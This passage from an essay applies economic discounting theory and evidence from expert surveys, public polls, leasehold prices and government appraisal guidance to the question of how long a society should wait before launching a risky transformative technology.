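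Ramsey also assumed that "no misfortunes will occur to sweep away accumulations", but the timing problem involves the risk of just such a misfortune, because a failed transition would leave humanity short of Bliss forever. Even a tiny chance of an infinite shortfall makes the expected shortfall infinite, so his measure cannot distinguish a launch today at a 50% risk from a launch in two centuries at a risk of one in a billion. Never launching also has an infinite shortfall, because life never gets better.

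The device would work if humanity always recovered. Suppose that a failure costs as much as 10,000 years of Bliss, after which humanity reaches Bliss anyway, and that life during the wait is halfway to Bliss. The expected shortfall from waiting t years is then

t/2 + 10,000 · p(t)

which is smallest when the risk has fallen to 0.05%, after 69 years. Ramsey's method can therefore give a date for a recoverable disaster, but not for extinction.

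### What brings back a best date

A fixed end to the future, however distant, is enough to produce a best date. With a billion years ahead and r at 0.1, the threshold is again about one in 100 million, and a society that starts with a risk of 50% reaches it after 177 years. The wait is 108 years if the future lasts a million years, and 246 years if it lasts a trillion. Making the future a thousand times longer adds only 69 years because the risk falls exponentially. Even the longest of these waits is far shorter than the ten million years in Bostrom's exchange rate, which was not a forecast of the delay.

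Any constant background hazard also produces a best date. A hazard of one in a billion a year gives the same wait of 177 years, compared with 39 years at 0.1%. Cutting the hazard to a tenth adds at most 23 years to the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. In the common model, a risk threshold of 3% corresponds to a background hazard of about 0.3% and a wait of 28 years.

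Chichilnisky and colleagues show that a hazard can also solve the problem of adding up endless welfare fairly. They start from the idea that a fair planner should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone who ever lives. This is impossible with infinitely many people, because the chances add up to zero if each is zero and to more than one if each is any higher. They therefore give each person the same chance, conditional on that person's generation coming into existence. This works if welfare has upper and lower limits and the expected number of people is finite, as it is with a constant hazard and a stable population. The planner should then maximise total welfare, with each generation's welfare weighted by its chance of existing, which is hazard-based discounting.

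If a successful transition ended all danger, the expected number of people would be infinite and this method would fail. A best date would still exist, because the hazard before the transition limits how long it is worth waiting. Under the overtaking criterion, it is the date with the highest overall chance of success. So a society has a reason to stop waiting if it believes humanity could die out during the wait, even if it doesn't think extinction is inevitable.

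Arrow might object that equal weighting should not depend on such a lucky fact, because he thinks a sound ranking should cope with any physically possible set of options, even an unrealistic one. But Chichilnisky and colleagues note that the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and that people will probably never be able to rule out a devastating asteroid impact. A world in which humanity can wait forever in perfect safety may therefore not be physically possible, in which case even Arrow's standard would not require a ranking to cope with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Koopmans advised testing ethical principles in plausible worlds before choosing one. Equal weighting passes that test here because every plausible world contains some danger.

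A lower limit on transition risk can also end the wait. If researchers get the risk down to 1% after 39 years and can reduce it no further, waiting longer gains nothing. Without any background hazard, the society should launch then if life would improve by more than about 1%, and otherwise never. But if the risk only approaches 1% without ever reaching it, every later date is slightly safer, and there is again no best date. In practice, researchers would soon be unable to detect such small improvements, so a government would have little reason to wait for them.

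### Saving two thirds of income

Even when a best date exists, the wait can be very long, so the objection about sacrifice remains. Arrow raised this objection about saving, imagining an investment open only to the present generation, where each unit of consumption given up produces a small benefit every year forever. Without time preference, it would always be better for that generation to give up a little more, however much it had already given up, because infinitely many later people would gain.

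Arrow then considered a more ordinary case, in which every generation can invest at the same constant return. He left out population growth and technical progress, and assumed that η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is constant and above 1. If the future is endless and every generation counts equally, the best share of income to save is

1/η

whatever the return on capital is. Arrow cited estimates that η is 1.5 or less, so people should save at least two thirds of their income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", concluded that δ must be positive and tentatively suggested about 1%.

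But a δ of 1% doesn't solve the problem. In the same model, with a 5% return on capital, it lowers the share that people should save from 67% to 53%. Anyone who finds 67% implausible will probably object to 53% too.

The figure depends much more on how the economy works. In Arrow's calculation, a nation can keep adding capital without reducing the return. James Mirrlees extended Ramsey's problem in 1967 to include technical progress, which makes later people richer without any saving by earlier ones. Suppose technology improves steadily, each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before, and capital always earns a third of national income. In the long run, the share of income that people who give every generation equal weight should save is then one third divided by η, or 22% if η is 1.5. That is more than people in most rich countries save after replacing worn-out capital,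 but it is hardly impossible.

The timing problem has its own version of the sacrifice. Suppose that the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the transition risk starts at 50% and a success would end the danger. Waiting then improves humanity's chances quickly at first and slowly later:

| Wait | Overall chance of a successful transition |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10 years | 80.8% |
| 20 years | 91.4% |
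| 30 years | 94.6% |
| 39 years | 95.2% |

The last nine years of waiting raise the chance of survival by only 0.6 percentage points. For eight billion people, that would save fewer than 50 million lives on average. At today's rate, about 560 million people would die in those years, and a successful transition might have saved many of them. The extra nine years are therefore worthwhile only because of the people who might live later. Someone who gives those people equal weight should accept the delay, but it is easy to see why someone with a dying parent would not.

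### Limiting what a generation has to give up

In *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992), the philosopher John Broome asks how much the present generation should sacrifice for the future. Discounting is a strange way to answer this. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), Parfit instead proposed limiting what anyone can demand of one generation.

This is close to Arrow's view that each generation may favour itself. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, distinguishes the question of which outcome is best from the question of what people must do. Someone can therefore agree that 39 years is the best wait and still deny that people now alive have a duty to wait that long.

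In the timing problem, a limit on sacrifice can shorten the wait with little loss in the chance of success. Launching after 20 years instead of 39 lowers the society's chance by less than four percentage points. Launching after ten years lowers it by more than 14, so a ten-year limit is harder to defend. A δ of 1% would reduce the wait to 16 years, but it would also affect decisions that require no sacrifice from anyone.

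Launching early is still harder to excuse than saving too little, because it also endangers living people who would rather wait. A parent may spend her own money on her child instead of giving it to charity, but this doesn't entitle her to risk a neighbour's life for her child's sake. Similarly, a limit on how much people must sacrifice may excuse them from helping others without permitting them to impose a risk of extinction.

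It is also unclear whether waiting is a sacrifice. People who save two thirds of their income have to live on the other third, while people who wait for a safer transition keep what they have and go without cures that don't exist yet. This difference matters less once someone has built a system that could provide those cures. Refusing to deploy it would then be more like withholding treatment from a patient, and the people waiting would have a stronger claim that the delay is too great a sacrifice.

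### Why the curvature of utility does not shorten the wait

Another reply to Arrow keeps δ at zero and uses a higher η, which gives people less reason to save for richer generations. Chichilnisky and colleagues cite a theorem by Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz that generalizes this idea. If a plan wastes nothing and consumption never falls, some utility function makes it optimal without any discounting. The theorem relies on an assumption about technology that may not hold in a climate emergency, but in ordinary conditions equal weighting is compatible with very moderate saving.

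However, anyone who uses a high η to justify saving less for later generations should also favour enormous transfers to poor people today. Arrow's model needs an η of 5 to bring the saving rate down to 20%. Even at an η of 3, a pound is worth 125 times as much to one person as to another who is five times as rich. Beard and Kaczmarek quote a reply to Nordhaus in which Stern and a co-author point out that a transfer from the richer to the poorer would then be worthwhile even if more than 99% of the money were lost.

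The reply also does not shorten the wait for a transition. The next table assumes a transition risk that starts at 50% and an overwhelming prize for success. It also assumes a 5% return on capital and an η of 1.5 unless otherwise noted.

| Assumptions | Share of income to save | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0, no background hazard, future ends in a billion years | 67% | 177 years |
| δ = 0, background hazard of 0.1% | 65% | 39 years |
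| The same hazard, with η raised to 3 | 33% | 39 years |
| The same hazard, with δ raised to 1% | 52% | 16 years |

A small background hazard hardly changes how much people should save, but it shortens the wait by well over a century. Raising η halves the saving rate but doesn't change the date, because waiting is mainly meant to ensure that later people exist, not to make them richer.

If some danger remains after the transition, a higher η can even lengthen the wait, because it reduces how much a richer world improves people's lives. Suppose the hazard stays at 0.1% a year after a success. The society should wait 40 years if the increase in wealth makes life ten times better, but 59 years if η is high enough that the same increase makes life only one sixth better.

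## How much people, markets and governments discount the future

The values of δ in the earlier tables, such as 1% and 3%, were illustrative. Economists have tried to find the rates people actually hold by polling experts, asking the public to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later, and comparing the prices of very long leases. The results show what people prefer or recommend, so they are relevant to when a society ought to make the transition only if its government should follow its citizens' preferences, as the democratic argument holds.

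Much of this evidence doesn't separate δ from the effects of expected wealth and risk, or doesn't separate people's impatience within their own lives from their lower regard for people who live later. A society choosing a date for humanity as a whole needs an estimate of that lower regard, while a society that counts only people now alive needs an estimate of impatience within a life.

### What experts recommend

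In 2001 Weitzman polled more than 2,000 economists on the discount rate for climate policy and got an average of about 4%. He asked each for a single number, so nobody can tell how much of it was pure time preference. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), asked more than 200 experts about each component of the discount rate separately. Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes the results for pure time preference. The most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%, but the mean was 1.1% because some experts favoured much higher rates.

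These answers are recommendations, and an economist who recommended zero may be as impatient in her own life as one who recommended 3%. The experts thought that ethical questions should count for more than market evidence in choosing a discount rate, though most wanted to use both. Their answers are therefore partly moral opinions, which should be judged by the arguments for them and not by how many economists share them. Some may also have included a small allowance for the risk of extinction, as Stern did.

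The experts agreed much more about the overall social discount rate, and more than three quarters of them found 2% acceptable for projects without risk. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) later surveyed philosophers and found strong support for the same rate in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The survey included only 29 philosophers, all with expertise in discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

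Agreement on the total discount rate may be enough for climate policy. Nesje and colleagues put philosophers' and economists' views on discounting into DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, and found that both supported policies in line with the United Nations' climate targets. They warn that this agreement hides important ethical differences. Those differences matter a great deal to the timing problem, because a total rate of 2%, like a market return, is compatible with very different values of δ.

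### Lives now against lives later

Questions about saving lives come closer to measuring δ than questions about money, because being richer doesn't make a person's life matter less. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) surveyed 3,000 households in the United States, asking respondents to choose between programmes that would save different numbers of people at different times. For the median respondent, saving one person today was as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years.

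If these answers reflect only time preference, δ is about 7.2% a year over the first 25 years and 3.8% a year over the whole century, so no constant rate fits both. Between year 25 and year 100, the weight of a life falls by only about 2.7% a year. The median respondent therefore distinguishes much more sharply between now and the next generation than between the next generation and later ones. This is closer to the step that Phelps and Pollak described than to ordinary pure time preference.

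However, the answers may reflect doubt about the later programme's benefits more than pure time preference. Many respondents who preferred to save people now explained that society would find other ways to save people in the future. Someone who makes this prediction about medicine and technology could still think that a death in 2094 is as bad as a death in 1994. If respondents saw only a one-in-ten chance that the later programme would save people who would otherwise have died, a programme to save 45 people in a century's time would save 4.5 on average, which implies a δ of 1.5% rather than 3.8%.

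In 2003 the psychologist Shane Frederick found that different ways of asking people about present and future lives gave widely different discount rates. When he asked them to compare one death from pollution next year with one death from pollution in 100 years, most said the two were equally bad. This question is the better test of δ because it stipulates that the later person dies, so people can't assume a cure will be found. It suggests a rate of zero for most people. But it doesn't make them give anything up, as a choice between two programmes does, so they may give the high-minded answer.

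Cropper and colleagues also found that respondents favoured saving the young by more than the difference in remaining years would justify. The median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving seven 60-year-olds, although a 20-year-old has only about three times as many years left. Bostrom's calculation for people now alive doesn't give the young this extra weight, so a government that followed these respondents' preferences would move towards the longer wait that is better for the young.

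### What the price of a long lease shows

Few markets put a price on anything a century away, but the housing markets in the UK and Singapore do. People there can buy a home outright (a freehold) or for a fixed term (a leasehold), after which it returns to the freeholder. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) compared the prices of freeholds with those of leaseholds lasting between 99 and 999 years, using records of all housing transactions in each country and adjusting for differences between homes. Leaseholds of 100 years sold for over 10% less than otherwise identical freeholds, which means buyers paid that much extra to own the home beyond the first century.

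Suppose buyers discount future rents at a rate that exceeds the growth of rents by k a year. The years after year T then account for this share of a freehold's price:

e^(−kT)

If k were 5%, the years after the first 100 would account for only 0.7% of the price. A share of 10% implies a k of 2.3%, and a larger share implies a lower k. After allowing for slow growth in rents, Giglio and colleagues estimate that the discount rate for payments a century away is below 2.6%.

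This makes a high δ unlikely. In their review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom expect British consumption to grow by 1.5% a year and set η at 1.25, so the discount for growing wealth is about 1.9%. Subtracting that from 2.6% leaves at most 0.7% for δ and the risk premium combined. Rents are risky, so δ alone should be even lower, unless buyers expect much slower growth.

The price of a long lease is very weak evidence of how much anyone cares about future generations. A couple who buy a 150-year lease and plan to sell in ten years need to think only about what the next buyer will pay for a 140-year lease, and that buyer can reason the same way. A chain of people who each care only about their own lifetimes can therefore put a high price on rents that none of them will live to collect.

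Later work on the same question also makes it harder to infer δ from market returns. In *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues found that discount rates for property fall steeply the further ahead the payoff is, reaching 2.6% beyond 100 years. A constant δ cannot explain the fall, so something else must, such as how buyers judge the risk of rents at different dates. Returns on property over the next few years probably reflect mostly risk, which makes them poor evidence of δ.

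### What governments use

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) is the British government's manual for appraising public projects. The Treasury last revised it in October 2026 to change its approach to discounting. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) had reported in September that a lower discount rate was coming, as part of plans to boost investment. The University of York reports that ministers accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

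Nearly all of the fall in the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% comes from Freeman and Groom's new allowance for rare economic disasters, so the fall does not mean that officials decided to care more about later generations. Freeman and Groom recommended leaving δ at 0.5%, though they also considered 0% plausible, and wrote that high-quality estimates of social preferences are "scarce".

Their evidence included an open survey in early 2026, which asked respondents to recommend a value for δ, and online panels with 20 academics. The Treasury's figure matches the median in the 2018 survey of experts, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the field is small and the same people have produced much of the evidence and the advice. Freeman and Groom wrote the 2018 survey with Drupp and Nesje, who both sat on the 2026 panels, as did Cropper.

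The Treasury has also had doubts about applying δ to distant generations. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) required officials to repeat their calculations with δ set to zero for any project lasting more than 50 years, because Stern had concluded that pure time preference is not ethically defensible when a decision irreversibly moves significant wealth from the future to the present. A reckless transition would be an extreme case of such a decision.

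Under the February rates, £100 of benefit in a century was worth £5.08 today, and that test, which leaves out δ, raised the value to £7.74. Freeman and Groom recommended abolishing the test and publishing the undiscounted benefits instead, so that people can discuss fairness separately. Under the rates they recommended, which still include δ, the same £100 is worth £7.78. Changing the allowances for growth and risk therefore raises the value of the benefit about as much as removing pure time preference from the February rates.

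For health, the February guidance left out the discount for growing wealth. The remaining rate of 1.5%, which fell slightly after 30 years, combined δ with an allowance for catastrophe. At these rates, saving one life today was worth about as much as saving 3.6 lives 100 years later, compared with 45 for Cropper's median respondent. If the survey answers measure what citizens want, British officials have been far more patient than the public, and by the democratic argument they should discount later lives much more heavily.

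The old 1% allowance for catastrophe is a poor estimate of the background hazard in the common model. If all of it were a chance of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Freeman and Groom explain that the allowance combined existential risk with individual mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, without specifying how much of each. For the largest transformational projects and for effects more than 125 years away, they recommend analysing welfare directly instead of applying a standard rate. For irreversible losses, such as the extinction of a species, they prefer methods that account for the value of keeping options open, as the threshold formula does.

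American practice has changed more abruptly. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance on how federal agencies should analyse regulations. The 2003 version used discount rates of 3%, based on the return on government bonds, and 7%, based on the average pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced them with 2%, based on more recent bond yields, and lower rates for effects beyond 30 years. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the one from 2003.

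The choice of rate matters greatly for distant benefits. A $100 benefit a century from now is worth about $14 today at a constant 2%, $5 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%. None of these rates contains a separate figure for δ, and Americans' concern for their descendants presumably did not fall sharply in the 14 months between the two decisions. The 2003 circular acknowledges that people's impatience about their own consumption may be the wrong basis for weighing one generation against another, and it lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a regulation has important effects on later generations.

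### How far the measured rates move the date

The table applies the common model to these estimates, with an initial transition risk of 50%. For humanity as a whole, it assumes a background hazard of 0.1% a year, an r of 0.1 and an overwhelmingly large prize. For people now alive, it uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% and a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Source of the estimate | δ | Risk threshold for humanity | Best wait for humanity | Best wait for people now alive, if life only gets longer | The same, if life also becomes twice as good |
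|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' most common answer | 0 | 1% | 39 years | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| Experts' median | 0.5% | 5.7% | 22 years | 9.7 years | 8.7 years |
| Leasehold prices, upper limit | 0.7% | 7.4% | 19 years | 9.9 years | 8.5 years |
| Experts' mean | 1.1% | 11% | 15 years | 10.1 years | 8.1 years |
| Public, lives in 100 years | 3.8% | 28% | 5.8 years | 11.8 years | 6.2 years |
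| Public, lives in 25 years | 7.2% | 42% | 1.7 years | 13.5 years | 4.9 years |

For humanity, even the modest disagreement among experts affects the best date. Using their median rate instead of their most common one shortens the wait by 17 years and lowers the overall chance of a successful transition from 95% to 92%. Using the mean shortens the wait by another six years. For people now alive, the experts' rates change the best date by little more than a year in either direction, so someone who holds the existing-people view has little need to resolve the disagreement about δ.

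Using the public's answers would greatly change the decision for humanity. With a δ of 3.8%, the overall chance of success is only 71%. The short waits in the last two rows also depend on life becoming vastly better. If respondents thought the later programme had a one-in-ten chance of making a difference, the corrected rate is 1.5%, which gives a wait of 13 years. How people understood one survey question could therefore matter more than the gap between the experts' median and mean.

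A planner also shouldn't pick one of the public's two rates and apply it forever, since the same people gave both answers. A weight of 1/(1 + 0.058t)² on welfare t years from now comes close to matching both. If there were no danger after a successful transition, a planner who used these weights today would choose to wait about four and a half years. But the heavy discount on the near future would start again each year, so people who kept reconsidering the decision would launch after only three years, at a risk of 37%. This is Ramsey's problem again, and it leads people to take a greater risk than they would choose today.

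Using a headline discount rate in place of δ would be a worse mistake. The 2% rate that experts accept would give a wait of 11 years, half the wait their median δ implies. The American rate of 7%, which measures the return on private capital, would have humanity go ahead in less than two years, at a risk of more than 40%.
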